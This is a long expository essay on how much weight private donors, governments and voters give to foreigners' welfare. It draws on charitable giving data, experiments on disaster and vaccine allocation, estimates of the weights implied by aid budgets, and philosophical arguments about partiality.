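American charities received an estimated $617.20 billion in 2025 from individuals, bequests, foundations and corporations, according to Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). Charities in "international affairs" received $33.02 billion, a little over 5% of the total. Religion received $151.58 billion, and human services, which include food banks and shelters, received $99.50 billion.

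New Zealanders give 8.7% of their private donations to international development, according to an estimate published in 2015. In the UK, Atkinson and colleagues estimated that overseas development received 20% to 40% of donations from 1978 to 2004, while a later estimate for international charities is 14%. These figures probably cover different sets of charities, so they are a poor basis for comparing the countries' generosity to foreigners. In all three countries, most donations go to domestic causes.

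Giving USA's international affairs category is a rough measure of how much American giving goes abroad. *Could US charitable giving eclipse the government as a source of aid?* (Ainsworth, 2025) explains that the category covers American non-profits that describe themselves as working in international affairs. If a church in Texas pays for a clinic in Malawi, its members' gifts count as religion. Gifts to a foundation count under foundations, even if the foundation later spends the money on vaccines abroad. Giving USA also leaves out gifts made directly to foreign charities and money that migrants send to their relatives.

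These totals don't show how much religious giving goes abroad. If a tenth did, the foreign share of all donations would rise from 5% to almost 8%, and if a fifth did, to about 10%. The 5% figure could therefore leave out half of what Americans give to foreigners, but counting the rest probably wouldn't eliminate the home bias.

The estimates also change after publication. Ainsworth reported $35.54 billion for international affairs in 2024, but Giving USA now describes the $33.02 billion for 2025 as a rise of 4.1%, which implies about $31.7 billion for 2024.

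### What a split of $1,000 implies

Suppose Karim has $1,000 to give to people who can't afford food. He gives $750 to a food bank in his own city and $250 to a charity that feeds people abroad. In 2025, American donors as a whole gave to human services and international affairs in about the same proportion.

Karim thinks that the good a charity does grows with the logarithm of his gift. Let e be how many times as much good the foreign charity does with a gift of the same size, and p the probability that the money reaches the people it is meant for. He has no doubts about the food bank. With L for local people and F for foreigners, he maximizes:

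α_L ln(x_L) + α_F · e · p · ln(x_F), with x_L + x_F = 1,000

As in the survey's $1,000 question, the last dollar counts equally on both sides at his preferred split, so the relative weight on foreigners is:

α_F / α_L = (x_F / x_L) / (e · p)

Karim gives the foreign charity a third as much as the food bank. If the two do equal good and the money certainly arrives, his relative weight on foreigners is 0.33. The same gift implies very different weights under other beliefs:

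| What Karim believes about the foreign charity | e · p | Weight implied by the $750/$250 split | Weight below which he should give it nothing, if both charities are large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal good per dollar, money certain to arrive | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Ten times the good, money certain to arrive | 10 | 0.033 | 0.1 |
| Ten times the good, even chance of arriving | 5 | 0.067 | 0.2 |
| Ten times the good, one chance in ten of arriving | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

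The last column drops the assumption that each dollar does less good than the one before, because a charity that spends millions can use Karim's last dollar about as well as his first. If he cared only about the people helped, he would give everything to whichever charity did more good after weighting, and he would choose the food bank only if his weight on foreigners were below 1/(e · p). A donor who splits a small gift between two large charities probably wants to have done something for both causes, so the exact split is weak evidence of how he weighs the people they help.

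Karim may be wrong about how effective the charities are. If he thinks they are equally effective, his weight is 0.33. If he then learns that the foreign one does ten times as much good, he would give it about $769 instead of $250. But if he already knew this when he chose to give $250, his weight is 0.033, and telling him again would change nothing. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to tell donors how effective the charities are and see whether they still favor the one at home.

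### Offering donors both charities

New Zealand has more domestic charities than international ones, which may be part of the reason its donors give at home. Knowles and Sullivan (2017) removed this difference by offering one charity of each kind. As a reward for completing a survey, participants could direct a donation either to World Vision, for families in developing countries, or to the Salvation Army, for families in New Zealand, and 72% chose the Salvation Army. The University of Otago's account of Knowles's research gives the figure as 77%.

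The most common reason for choosing the Salvation Army was that charity begins at home. Others said they had seen its good work locally. Those who chose World Vision mostly said that people in poor countries needed help more and had less of it available, though some chose it because they had donated to it before. The two charities therefore differed in familiarity as well as in where they would spend the money.

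Genç and colleagues (2019) separated these in a discrete choice experiment, in which participants choose between options that differ in several features and researchers infer from their choices how much each feature counts. The donations differed in how effective they were, how needy the recipients were, and whether the money would go to New Zealand, a nearby country or a distant one. Nearly half of the participants gave the most weight to location and preferred New Zealand. These people resemble the Karim who already knows. However, participants may not have believed that a distant charity would be as effective as described.

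The preference also appears within countries. Knowles told The Spinoff's *Where Kiwis donate their money* that people on New Zealand's South Island choose a South Island charity over a North Island one nine times out of ten, and that North Islanders do the reverse. Both groups are giving to compatriots, so national loyalty can't explain this. In another field experiment, donors could choose between a nearby charity and a more distant one that provided the same good, and they still tended to choose the closer one.

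### Hurricane Katrina

Donors may also favour a group within their own country. *What Determines Giving to Hurricane Katrina Victims?* (Fong and Luttmer, 2009) tested whether Americans gave less to victims of another race. In June 2006, ten months after the storm, 1,343 people from a broadly representative panel watched a slide show about Slidell, Louisiana, or Biloxi, Mississippi. They then divided $100 between themselves and the local chapter of Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. For most participants, one decision in ten was chosen by lottery and carried out.

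Some people saw photographs of mostly black victims and others saw photographs of mostly white victims. The backgrounds also differed, which might affect giving, so Fong and Luttmer showed other groups the same pictures with every person replaced by a solid blue shape. They measured the effect of race by subtracting the difference in giving between the two sets of blue-shape pictures from the difference between the two sets of originals.

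Participants gave $65 on average, and 44% gave the whole $100. Pictures of black victims lowered giving by about $2, which is not distinguishable from zero, though the data are also consistent with a drop of as much as $10. White participants' reactions depended on how they had answered a question before the experiment, "How close do you feel to your ethnic or racial group?" Those who felt close or very close to other whites gave about $17 less when the victims were black, while those who did not feel close gave about $13 more. The first group made up 57% of white participants, so the two reactions mostly offset each other, and whites overall gave about $4 less.

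Similarly, black participants who felt close to their group favoured black victims. But 90% of black participants felt close to their group, so the comparison depends on about 22 people who didn't.

The study did not randomly assign participants' feelings of closeness, so something correlated with them, such as politics or upbringing, might be the real cause. The photographs changed the perceived gap between the black and white shares of the people Habitat helped by only 16 percentage points, and a clearer signal might have had a larger effect.

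Participants also gave about $4 more when the narrator said the city was poorer than average. Hearing that residents had helped each other or prepared for hurricanes did not clearly change how much participants gave, but it did raise their support for government spending on the victims. White participants supported such spending less when the pictures showed black victims, by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not their own gifts changed.

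The amounts donated in the experiment are a poor guide to how much people ordinarily give. Participants said they would have given Habitat only about $20 if it had written to them at home. Those who received the $100 before the slide show donated about $15 less than those who had a one-in-ten chance of receiving it.

### Deaths that make the news

Donors can't respond to a disaster they haven't heard about, and neither can officials who rely on the news. In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the US government sent the victims no relief. A year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250. Two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released US relief.

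Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied whether this happens regularly, using data on 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, then part of the US government's aid agency, sent relief to 19% of them. An ambassador or another senior official had to declare the disaster first, and one criterion was that a response served American interests.

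Worse disasters get both more coverage and more relief, so comparing covered disasters with ignored ones would mislead. Eisensee and Strömberg instead used the Olympic Games and "news pressure", the number of minutes that the evening broadcasts gave to their top three stories. Both changed how much coverage disasters got, but neither was related to how many people the disasters killed or affected.

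Disasters during the Olympics were about 5 percentage points less likely to be on the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. A disaster during the Games needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one at another time. A disaster when news pressure was highest needed about six times as many deaths as one when news pressure was lowest.

News coverage raised the chance of relief by at most about 16 percentage points on average. Some disasters, such as the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, would have received relief anyway. For disasters that made the news only when there was little other news, the estimated increase was about 70 percentage points, though this estimate is imprecise.

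Eisensee and Strömberg also calculated how many people must die in different regions for a disaster to have the same chance of appearing on American television, holding constant the type of disaster, the year and month, and the number of people affected:

| Region | Deaths for equal coverage |
|---|---|
| Europe | 1 |
| South and Central America | 3 |
| Asia | 43 |
| Africa | 45 |
| Pacific | 91 |

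These ratios look more dramatic than the differences behind them because coverage rises with the logarithm of deaths. A disaster in Africa was 21 percentage points less likely to be covered than a similar one in Europe, and the chance of coverage rose by about 13 points with each tenfold increase in deaths. Making up the 21 points therefore takes about 1.6 tenfold increases (21/13), or roughly 45 times as many deaths when calculated from the unrounded figures. The margin of error on the African figure is wide enough that the ratio could plausibly be anywhere between about 10 and 200.

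The ratios also describe television coverage, and they would be much smaller for relief. Based on the average effect of news, a 21-point gap in coverage lowers an African disaster's chance of relief by about 3 points, and about twice as many deaths would make up for that. Based on the estimate for borderline disasters, it would take about 25 times as many deaths. Neither figure includes any bias officials have apart from the news or measures how much Americans care about Africans. Editors choose stories they expect viewers to watch, and a network may have more cameras near Rome than near Bamako.

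The type of disaster mattered even more than the place. For each person killed by a volcano, 38,920 had to die in a food shortage for the same chance of coverage. Even a viewer who weighed all these deaths equally would hear mostly about volcanoes and earthquakes. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar skew in 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries since 2016. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires abroad drew far more attention than floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. Private donors get much of their information from the same media, so some of their apparent indifference to distant people is probably ignorance of what has happened to them.

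### How much of the home bias is preference

Tax rules explain little about where donations go. American donors can generally deduct gifts to American charities but not gifts made directly to foreign ones. However, an American charity that works abroad qualifies just as a local food bank does, so the rules affect which charities people give through more than where the money ends up.

Being asked to give probably matters more. The NonProfit Times' *Asks, Awareness Spurred Giving In 2025* (2026) reports, from GivingTuesday survey data, that requests for help drove U.S. giving that year. Churches and schools can ask the same people every week, whereas a charity in Malawi depends on an intermediary to ask on its behalf.

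General distrust of charities can't produce a home bias, because it would reduce giving to the food bank too. According to Give.org's *2026 Donor Trust Report* (2026), 12 of 13 types of charity saw a rise in the share of Americans with high trust in them between December 2024 and December 2025, so trust in different types seems to move together. Donors may still trust a charity more when they can watch it work, as some of the Salvation Army's supporters said they did. This kind of doubt cancels a tenfold advantage for the Karim in the table who sees one chance in ten that his money will arrive.

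About 91% of money donated in New Zealand stays in the country, 41 points more than an even split. When Knowles and Sullivan asked people to choose between a domestic and an overseas charity, with no tax benefit from either, 72% chose the domestic one, 22 points more than an even split. This suggests that about half of the home bias remains when both charities are equally available, or nearly two-thirds if the University of Otago's figure of 77% is right. The estimate is rough because it compares a share of money with a share of people, and the participants were giving away the researchers' money. Some of the remaining bias is also trust in a familiar charity, so preference, including the belief that charity ought to begin at home, probably accounts for somewhat less than half of the total.

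An even split is a lenient benchmark, however, because it ignores how much more a dollar can do abroad. If Karim had the relative weight of 0.6 implied by the average split in the survey by Cappelen and colleagues, and believed that the foreign charity did ten times as much good, he would send it $857 of his $1,000. Donors in hardly any country give that large a share abroad. Most of them either don't know or don't believe that a dollar does so much more good there, or they put much less weight on foreigners when choosing a charity than when answering a survey. Lower weight is the more likely explanation for the nearly half of Genç's participants who cared most about where the money went, even after learning how effective each donation was.

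## How much governments and voters weigh foreigners' welfare

Governments, like private donors, spend most of their money at home. But they can affect foreigners in more ways than donors can, because they also decide who may enter the country and who gets scarce medicine. Each of these policies implies a weight on foreigners' welfare, but governments may have chosen it for quite different reasons.

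### What a small aid budget can reveal

Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, calculates from World Bank data that the average person in a high-income country has 68 times the income of the average person in a low-income country at market exchange rates. Aid from rich countries is too small to change that gap much, so if welfare is logarithmic in income and every dollar arrives, an aid budget implies a weight on foreigners of about 1/68, or 0.015. Doubts about whether the money arrives raise the implied weight, as they did for Karim's gift to the foreign charity. If officials believe that a quarter of the money arrives, the weight is about 0.06. If they believe that only 1.5% arrives, they could weigh foreigners and citizens equally and still give almost nothing.

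Politics also makes it harder to infer concern for foreigners from aid. Foreigners can't vote, so a minister who cares about them may still cut aid to pay for something voters notice. Governments may also give aid to win allies. Alesina and Dollar found in 1998 that political and strategic considerations influenced where governments sent bilateral aid much more than recipients' poverty or the quality of their policies did.

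### The weight implied by American aid

In *Why World Redistribution Fails* (2002 working paper; published version 2005), Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki calculated how much weight the United States puts on foreigners' welfare. They first asked whether rich countries send so little abroad because high taxes discourage work. Even a government that cared equally about everyone would stop redistributing at some point for that reason.

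Their model covers 118 countries with about 93% of the world's population. In it, a government taxes all income at one rate and pays everyone the same cash grant. In one simulation, each country chose the best rate and grant for its own people. In another, a single planner who weighed everyone on Earth equally chose one rate and grant for the whole world.

The planner chose a tax rate of 62% and a yearly grant of $3,112, which was more than the average income in 73 of the countries. Americans sent an average of $16,432 each abroad. People worked less than half as many hours, but the planner still preferred this outcome because inequality in consumption fell so much (from a Gini coefficient of 0.69 to 0.25). In 1998 the United States gave $33 per American, or 0.10% of national income, the lowest share among 21 donor countries. The cost of taxation can't explain a gap as large as the one between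 $16,432 and $33.

Kopczuk and colleagues then allowed the United States to weigh foreigners less than Americans, and allowed corrupt politicians to take part of each transfer. The best policy then satisfies:

λ_US = (1 − a) · b · λ_j

λ is the extra welfare that one more dollar of public money would produce in a country, and j is the country receiving aid. The weight on its people is b, and a is the share of the transfer that is wasted. Since the model gives both values of λ, the product (1 − a) · b follows, after an adjustment for the cost of living.

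The weight the United States put on a foreigner's welfare, multiplied by the share of aid that arrived, was 0.16 for the average foreigner, 0.82 for the French, 0.08 for Poles, 0.0035 for Indians and 0.0005 for Ethiopians. If no aid was wasted, the United States valued an Ethiopian's welfare at 1/2000 of an American's. If it valued both equally, it must have believed that one dollar in 2,000 arrived. If 5% arrived, the weight on an Ethiopian's welfare was 0.01.

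Kopczuk and colleagues prefer to read the figures as how much waste a government would have to expect if it cared equally about everyone. They acknowledge they can't separate waste from low concern, but waste would have to be almost total to explain the Ethiopian figure alone.

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) gives some idea of how much money well-designed aid would lose. It covers cash transfers in 34 countries that contain 76% of the world's extremely poor people. Officials can't observe what each household consumes, so they would have to rely on signs of poverty such as housing materials. Cutting extreme poverty from 13% to 1% in this way would cost $211 billion a year, four times the cost with perfect information. Households would still receive all of that money, but even if we counted three quarters of it as wasted, the weight on an Ethiopian would rise only from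 0.0005 to 0.002.

The weights also depend on how strongly the planner prefers equality, which Kopczuk and colleagues represent with a parameter v. A higher v, like a higher γ in the $1,000 question, makes a dollar for a poor person count for more, so a government that withholds the dollar must be placing a lower weight on that person's welfare.

| Implied weight, if no aid is wasted | v = 0.5 | v = 2 (main case) | v = 5 |
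|---|---|---|---|
| Average foreigner | 0.198 | 0.159 | 0.139 |
| Pole | 0.202 | 0.080 | 0.013 |
| Indian | 0.0235 | 0.0035 | 0.0001 |

The weight on an Indian is low in every column, but it falls more than 200-fold between the first and the last, so the exact figures mean little.

The implied weight also depends surprisingly little on the size of the aid budget. Kopczuk and colleagues took λ from the simulation in which no money crosses borders, which is a reasonable approximation because actual aid was so small. Doubling American aid to Ethiopia would hardly have changed λ there, and therefore the implied weight. The figure of 1/2000 mainly reflects how poor Ethiopians were. It implies that an impartial government would have given far more, but it would be almost the same for a country that gave 0.1% of its income as for one that gave 0.2%.

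### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The donor countries that report to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gave $174.3 billion in foreign aid in 2025, or 0.26% of their combined national income, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Aid fell by 23.1% after inflation, the largest fall on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounted for three quarters of the decline, and Germany became the largest donor for the first time. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7%.

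In June the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) forecast that official aid would fall a further 6.9% in 2026, and that direct aid from donor countries to sub-Saharan Africa would fall 11.6%. The OECD attributes the cuts to strained budgets, geopolitical tension, and pressure to spend more on defence and domestic priorities.

A study of cash transfers estimates that nearly ending extreme poverty worldwide would cost $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of world GDP. Rich countries gave a little over half that amount in aid in 2025, much of it for other purposes.

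American aid fell by more than half in a single year after a change of government, but Americans' concern for foreigners probably didn't fall that quickly. In 2025, Ukraine received $44.9 billion from donor countries and the EU institutions, much of it in loans, while all the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. That is over $1,000 for each Ukrainian and about $25 for each person in the least developed countries. Europeans may feel closer to Ukrainians, but their governments also have a strong interest in how the war ends, so the ratio doesn't measure how much they care about each group.

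### What voters believe about aid

Many voters who want less aid don't know how little there is. In a 2025 poll by KFF, an American health policy research organisation, 86% of adults overestimated the share of the federal budget that goes to foreign aid. The average guess was 26%, and the true share was about 1%. At first 58% said the US spent too much on aid, but only 34% said so after hearing the true figure.

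Americans have overestimated aid's share of the budget for decades. The Institute for Governance and Civics (2026) at Florida State University reports that in 1963 large majorities thought aid took more than 10% of the budget. In a survey commissioned by the Rockefeller Foundation (2026), which itself funds aid, 35% guessed that aid had taken at least 20% of the budget before the cuts, and 8% guessed more than half.

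Americans' preferred share is about 10%, according to the Institute for Governance and Civics. Someone who thinks that aid takes 25% of the budget and should take 10% will support cuts, even though aid actually takes about 1%, a tenth of what they prefer. Ten percent of a budget of roughly $7 trillion would be $700 billion a year, more than twice the estimated cost of nearly ending extreme poverty. Few respondents probably had such a sum in mind. They may have chosen their preferred share by subtracting some amount from their guess of the current one.

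The answers do make aid policy weaker evidence of how much voters care about foreigners. If voters want aid cut because they think it is enormous, the cut reflects a mistaken belief. But a third of Americans still thought that 1% was too much, and misinformation about the budget can't explain their view. They might doubt that aid works, or think that the government shouldn't spend taxes on foreigners.

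Some voters were aware of the cuts' effects. In a later KFF poll, 59% said that the Trump administration's changes had harmed health in developing countries, while 31% thought they had helped reduce the budget deficit.

### Surveys on global redistribution

When researchers describe a specific policy and its cost, majorities in rich countries often support giving foreigners much more than they get now. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, surveyed 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the UK about a "Global Climate Scheme" that would cap global carbon emissions, sell permits to polluting firms, and use the revenue to pay every adult in the world the same basic income. Even after being told how much a typical person in their country would lose, 54% of Americans and 76% of Europeans supported the scheme.

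Respondents may say yes to look generous, so Fabre and colleagues checked for this with a list experiment and a petition. In the list experiment, people said how many policies on a list they supported without saying which. Some saw a list that included the scheme and others saw one that didn't, so the difference between the average counts estimates support for the scheme without anyone revealing their own view. This estimate was not significantly lower than the support people stated openly. For the petition, people were asked to sign after being told that the head of state's office would receive the results. American support held steady, and European support fell by 7 percentage points to 69%.

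This is better evidence that respondents sincerely support the scheme than that they care about foreigners. In written comments, they liked it more for being international and helping the climate than for reducing poverty. Majorities would also increase foreign aid, but only under conditions such as the money being well spent and other rich countries giving more too. These respondents may care about foreigners but refuse to pay unless others do, or believe that much aid is wasted.

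In Fabre's later survey of 12,001 people in 11 high-income countries, respondents divided the revenue from a global wealth tax among five uses, including public services in low-income countries, before they could tell what the survey was about. On average they gave those services 17.5%, slightly less than an equal share of 20%, and 87% of respondents gave them something.

At first sight the answer looks almost impartial. But low-income countries have about 625 million people, while France has about 68 million. Suppose that the other four uses help only French people, that everyone in each group benefits equally, and that welfare is logarithmic in the amount each person receives. A respondent who weighed everyone equally would then divide the money in proportion to population, and would send about 90% abroad. A French respondent who sends 17.5% has a relative weight of:

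(17.5 / 82.5) × (68 / 625) ≈ 0.02

Respondents were probably treating the five uses as five good causes that each deserved something, and almost certainly weren't thinking about population. The same answer therefore gives a weight of nearly 1 if we compare causes and 0.02 if we compare people.

Fabre also found that people rarely mention global inequality when asked an open question about their concerns. Their main worry is the cost of living. Politicians can ignore a policy that most voters would accept but few would base their vote on. Politicians may also underestimate support for such a policy, as voters do. The median respondent's guess about support for the climate scheme in their own country was 16 percentage points too low.

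### Migration

Letting someone move to a richer country can benefit them far more than aid usually does. After adjusting for prices, average income in high-income countries is 28 times that in low-income countries. A migrant wouldn't gain the whole difference, since part of it comes from schooling and other things people bring with them, but much of it comes from where they work.

Suppose that Leila earns $4,000 a year as a cleaner in a poor country and could earn $20,000 in a rich one, at comparable prices. With logarithmic welfare, moving would raise her welfare by ln(20,000/4,000), or about 1.6. A citizen of the rich country who lives on $40,000 loses about 1/40,000 for each dollar that her arrival costs them. If C is the total yearly cost to all citizens, a government that considers only these effects and puts a relative weight of α on Leila should keep her out when:

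C / 40,000 > α · 1.6

| Relative weight on Leila | Yearly cost to citizens above which exclusion is best |
|---|---|
| 1 | $64,000 |
| 0.6 | $39,000 |
| 0.1 | $6,400 |
| 0.01 | $640 |

Every rich country limits immigration from poorer ones, and few voters want to remove the limits. To support them, a voter with the relative weight of 0.6 implied by the average split in the $1,000 survey would have to believe that Leila costs other people nearly twice her salary each year. A voter with a weight of 0.01 would only have to believe that she costs them $640, perhaps through lower wages or crowded schools. Both voters would support the same policy, so we can't tell from it whether voters have low weights or high estimates of the cost.

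A government that gave foreigners' welfare zero weight would still admit any migrant whose work and taxes left citizens better off. If it turned such migrants away, it could be mistaken about their effects, or it could be protecting something the calculation leaves out, such as a shared language or the pace of social change. It could also be hostile to foreigners and give their welfare a negative weight, so that a migrant's gain counts against admission.

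Voters may also see a moral difference between declining to admit someone and harming them, and may feel much more responsible for people already inside the border. Rich countries spent $23.0 billion of their 2025 aid budgets on refugees in their own territory, almost as much as the $23.5 billion they gave directly to all the least developed countries. Asylum law requires some of this spending, so it doesn't show that voters care more about refugees once they have arrived.

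### COVID-19 vaccines

A vaccine dose is easier to compare across countries than a dollar, because it protects a person's life whether they are rich or poor. *How should COVID-19 vaccines be distributed between the Global North and South* (Steinert, Sternberg and colleagues, 2022) reports that in October 2022, almost 80% of people in high-income countries were vaccinated, while 80% of people in low-income countries were still waiting for a first dose. Over the previous 12 months, high-income countries had administered almost 100 doses per 100 people and low-income countries 27. The EU had not donated about a quarter of the doses it had promised to the international sharing scheme COVAX, and the United States had not donated almost half of the doses it had promised.

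Steinert and colleagues asked 6,030 unvaccinated people in six European countries, all of whom wanted a COVID-19 vaccine, who should be vaccinated first. Each person chose eight times between someone in their own country and someone in a low-income country, who would otherwise wait substantially longer. The candidates also differed in age, employment and risk of dying from COVID-19, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

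The second column below gives the odds that respondents chose the foreigner when the candidates were alike in age, risk and employment. The third column converts those odds into a percentage.

| Respondents' country | Odds of choosing the foreigner | Chance of choosing the foreigner |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1.79 | 64% |
| Italy | 1.74 | 64% |
| Sweden | 1.43 | 59% |
| France | 1.37 | 58% |
| Poland | 0.99 | 50% |
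| Germany | 0.69 | 41% |

The survey described the foreigner's country as having a poor healthcare system, so that person had more to lose by waiting. An impartial respondent should have chosen the foreigner, and a slightly partial one might have too. These results therefore don't mean that Spaniards cared more about foreigners than about other Spaniards.

Even in Germany, medical risk mattered much more than nationality. An increased risk of dying multiplied a candidate's odds of being chosen by 5.63, so respondents would choose a foreigner at increased risk over a compatriot at average risk about 80% of the time. On a logarithmic scale, being foreign lowered a candidate's odds about a fifth as much as increased risk raised them. If respondents took "increased" to mean twice the risk, and responded equally to each percentage increase in risk, a foreigner needed about 16% more risk than a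 compatriot to be equally likely to be chosen, which gives a relative weight of about 0.86. If they took it to mean five times the risk, the weight is about 0.7. Allowing for the foreigner's worse healthcare would lower both weights.

The German survey took place in April 2021, at the peak of a wave of infections, when only a quarter of Germans had received a first dose. The other surveys took place two months later, when cases were low and over half of people had received one. The German sample was also older and at higher medical risk, and across the countries, older and high-risk respondents were less willing to put the foreigner first. People who felt they needed the vaccine themselves may therefore have been less concerned for foreigners, although the design can't prove this.

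Other surveys mostly found that people were more generous than their governments. According to *Prioritization preferences for COVID-19 vaccination are consistent across five countries*, most studies find majority support for donating vaccines to low-income countries. Klumpp, Monfared and Vollmer (2022), in *Public opinion towards global distribution of COVID-19 vaccines*, describe choice experiments with 1,003 Germans and 1,000 Americans. Steinert and colleagues report that Germans and Americans in a choice experiment favoured countries with more deaths and fewer intensive care beds, even when they imagined that they or a vulnerable relative were still waiting.

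Support was lower when a question mentioned what the respondent's own country would give up. In one American survey, only 40% favoured donating at least a tenth of the country's doses. Germans who compared international agreements on sharing vaccines preferred those that cost their households less and vaccinated more Germans, and they liked an alliance of only EU countries best. Governments faced choices more like these than a choice between two named patients.

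### Which case gives the best evidence

The vaccine experiments give the best estimate of how citizens weigh foreigners. Respondents compared one dose with one dose, so γ and doubts about whether aid money arrives mattered little. The researchers also described each candidate's medical need. But respondents gave up nothing, and differences between healthcare systems make the weights hard to estimate precisely. The experiments are good evidence that many Europeans would vaccinate a foreigner at greater risk before a compatriot, but weaker evidence that they would wait longer for their own dose.

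Governments' use of their doses is harder to interpret. The RAND Corporation estimated that poor countries' limited access to vaccines would cost the EU and the United States a combined $56 billion a year. If that is right, even governments with no concern for foreigners had reason to share more doses, so those that held doses back may have feared angry voters or doubted the estimate.

Aid is the second most informative source of evidence about these weights. It yields a numerical estimate, but that estimate combines concern for foreigners with beliefs about waste, and it changes greatly with the assumed value of equality. Evidence about how much aid reaches recipients could narrow the range, and it already makes near-total waste an unlikely explanation for the lowest weights. Migration policy is the least informative, because voters disagree about whether migrants make citizens worse off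 at all, and some of what voters want to protect has no price.

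## The view that partiality is right, and distrust of impartial people

People who weigh a stranger less than a friend often don't regard this as a failing. In the $1,000 survey, respondents who were asked what was morally right gave the closer person almost as much as other respondents did. Some philosophers agree with them and think that weighing everybody equally is a moral mistake. Others accept partiality only where an impartial observer could approve of it, and think much of it fails this test.

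### Relationships as reasons

In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), the English philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. He considered the suggestion that the man may save her because morality permits husbands to do so in such situations. Williams replied that the wife might hope her husband would save her simply because she is his wife, and that a man who also considers whether morality permits it has "one thought too many".

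Williams also argued more broadly that people want to go on living largely because of the people and projects they care about. An impartial morality could require a man to give these up whenever doing so would produce more good overall. Williams thought this demand unreasonable, because without them the man might have no interest in living, let alone in improving the world.

The rescue case is weaker evidence for partiality than it seems, because the man saves one life whichever person he chooses. Even someone who weighed both people equally could accept his saving his wife. To find out how much extra weight she deserves, we would have to put two strangers, or fifty, on the other side.

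Samuel Scheffler, in "Relationships and Responsibilities" (1997), tried to explain where the extra weight comes from. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To value a friendship for its own sake is partly to see the friend's needs as giving you reasons to act that a stranger's similar needs don't give you.
2. People have good reason to value some of their relationships in this way.
3. So those relationships really do give them special responsibilities.

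Someone who sees no more reason to visit a friend in hospital than to visit any other patient doesn't value the friendship, even if they claim to. If Scheffler is right, we can't get rid of partiality without also giving up friendship.

Niko Kolodny argued in "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003) that our relationship with a person, rather than their qualities, justifies loving them and not someone else. If a father loved his daughter for her wit, he would have reason to prefer a wittier child, and to stop loving her if an illness dulled her mind. His reason for loving her is instead that she is his daughter and they have a history together, which no wittier child shares.

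One objection to special responsibilities is that they favour people who are already lucky. Suppose that Marta and Nikhil have the same illness. Marta has a rich brother who pays for her treatment, and Nikhil has no family. If relationships create responsibilities, the brother has less reason to help Nikhil than Marta, so Nikhil has no family to help him and also a weaker claim on the brother's help. Scheffler takes this objection seriously, and it grows stronger when whole countries are rich or poor.

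People also don't choose all their relationships, and custom distributes the duties that come with them unevenly. *Relational Responsibility*, a paper on special responsibilities, cites a finding that elderly women in Norway receive 34% more formal care if they have a son rather than a daughter, because care managers assume that daughters will provide care themselves. The paper argues that people can have responsibilities they never chose, but that choice helps determine how strong these are.

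### Impartial reasons for partial habits

R. M. Hare thought that everyone's interests count equally, but he approved of a good deal of partiality. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he distinguished two levels of moral thought. In everyday life, people do best to follow habits such as loyalty to friends, because they seldom have the time or knowledge to work out which act would do the most good, and when they try, they tend to cheat in their own favour. In calmer moments, they can think critically, counting everyone's interests equally, about which habits are worth having. Hare thought that people who did this would approve of parents' special love for their children, because if mothers cared equally about every child in the world, their sense of responsibility would be so diluted that children would be worse off.

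For example, suppose that 100 parents each have a free hour. Each knows their own child's fears and habits, so an hour does three units of good for that child and one unit for anybody else's. If all the parents stay at home, they do 300 units of good. If they all visit each other's children, they do 100. An impartial observer would want them to stay at home unless an hour would do more than three units of good for some other child.

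Singer used the same approach in *One World* (2002). The man rescuing his wife need not think about any rule, but we can still ask afterwards whether a society should encourage that kind of love. Singer thinks it should. Friendship also passes his test, since it makes most people's lives better and can't survive without some partiality. He finds much weaker grounds for favouring compatriots, because money does much more good for poor people in other countries.

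Defenders of partiality reply that Hare and Singer give the wrong justification for it. On Hare's account, a mother's devotion is right because such devotion is good for children in general, so she would lose her justification if state-run nurseries raised happier children. Scheffler and Kolodny would say that her reason is simply that this child is hers.

The two sides recommend much the same behaviour in ordinary family life. They disagree most when a stranger has far more at stake than a relative. Defenders of partiality are at a disadvantage in these cases because their arguments don't settle how much weight strangers should get. Relative weights on strangers of 0.9 and 0.01 both fit the claim that relationships give people extra reasons to help those close to them. The arguments are also strongest for family and friends. Citizens share no history with most of their compatriots, so a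 defence of favouring compatriots needs more than an analogy with friendship.

### Helping a stranger instead of a cousin

When Singer's mother developed Alzheimer's disease, he spent more on her care than his principles allowed, and said "it is different when it's your mother". McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, asked how people would have judged him if he had kept giving the money to strangers. They ran five studies with American participants, with 193 to 388 people in each after exclusions.

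In one of their stories, John sees somebody moving into a flat down the hall and helps with the furniture. The new tenant is a stranger in one version and a cousin he hasn't spoken to in years in another. Participants in the first study thought slightly better of John when he helped the stranger (d = 0.17). In a second pair of versions, the stranger and the cousin move in at the same time, and John has to choose. Participants now preferred the John who helped his cousin (d = 0.38) and found him more trustworthy (d = 0.48).

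Participants in all five studies preferred the man who chose his cousin, with effects on moral goodness from 0.35 to 0.64. The small bonus for helping a stranger when nobody else needed help was clear only in the first two studies. Participants also blamed John more for playing video games while his cousin carried furniture than while a stranger did.

These judgments are fairly mild. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, participants still rated John's moral goodness at 4.91 when he chose the stranger, against 5.35 when he chose his cousin. But the relatives in the first four studies were no closer than cousins, and John barely knew his cousin. McManus and colleagues expect larger effects for closer relatives.

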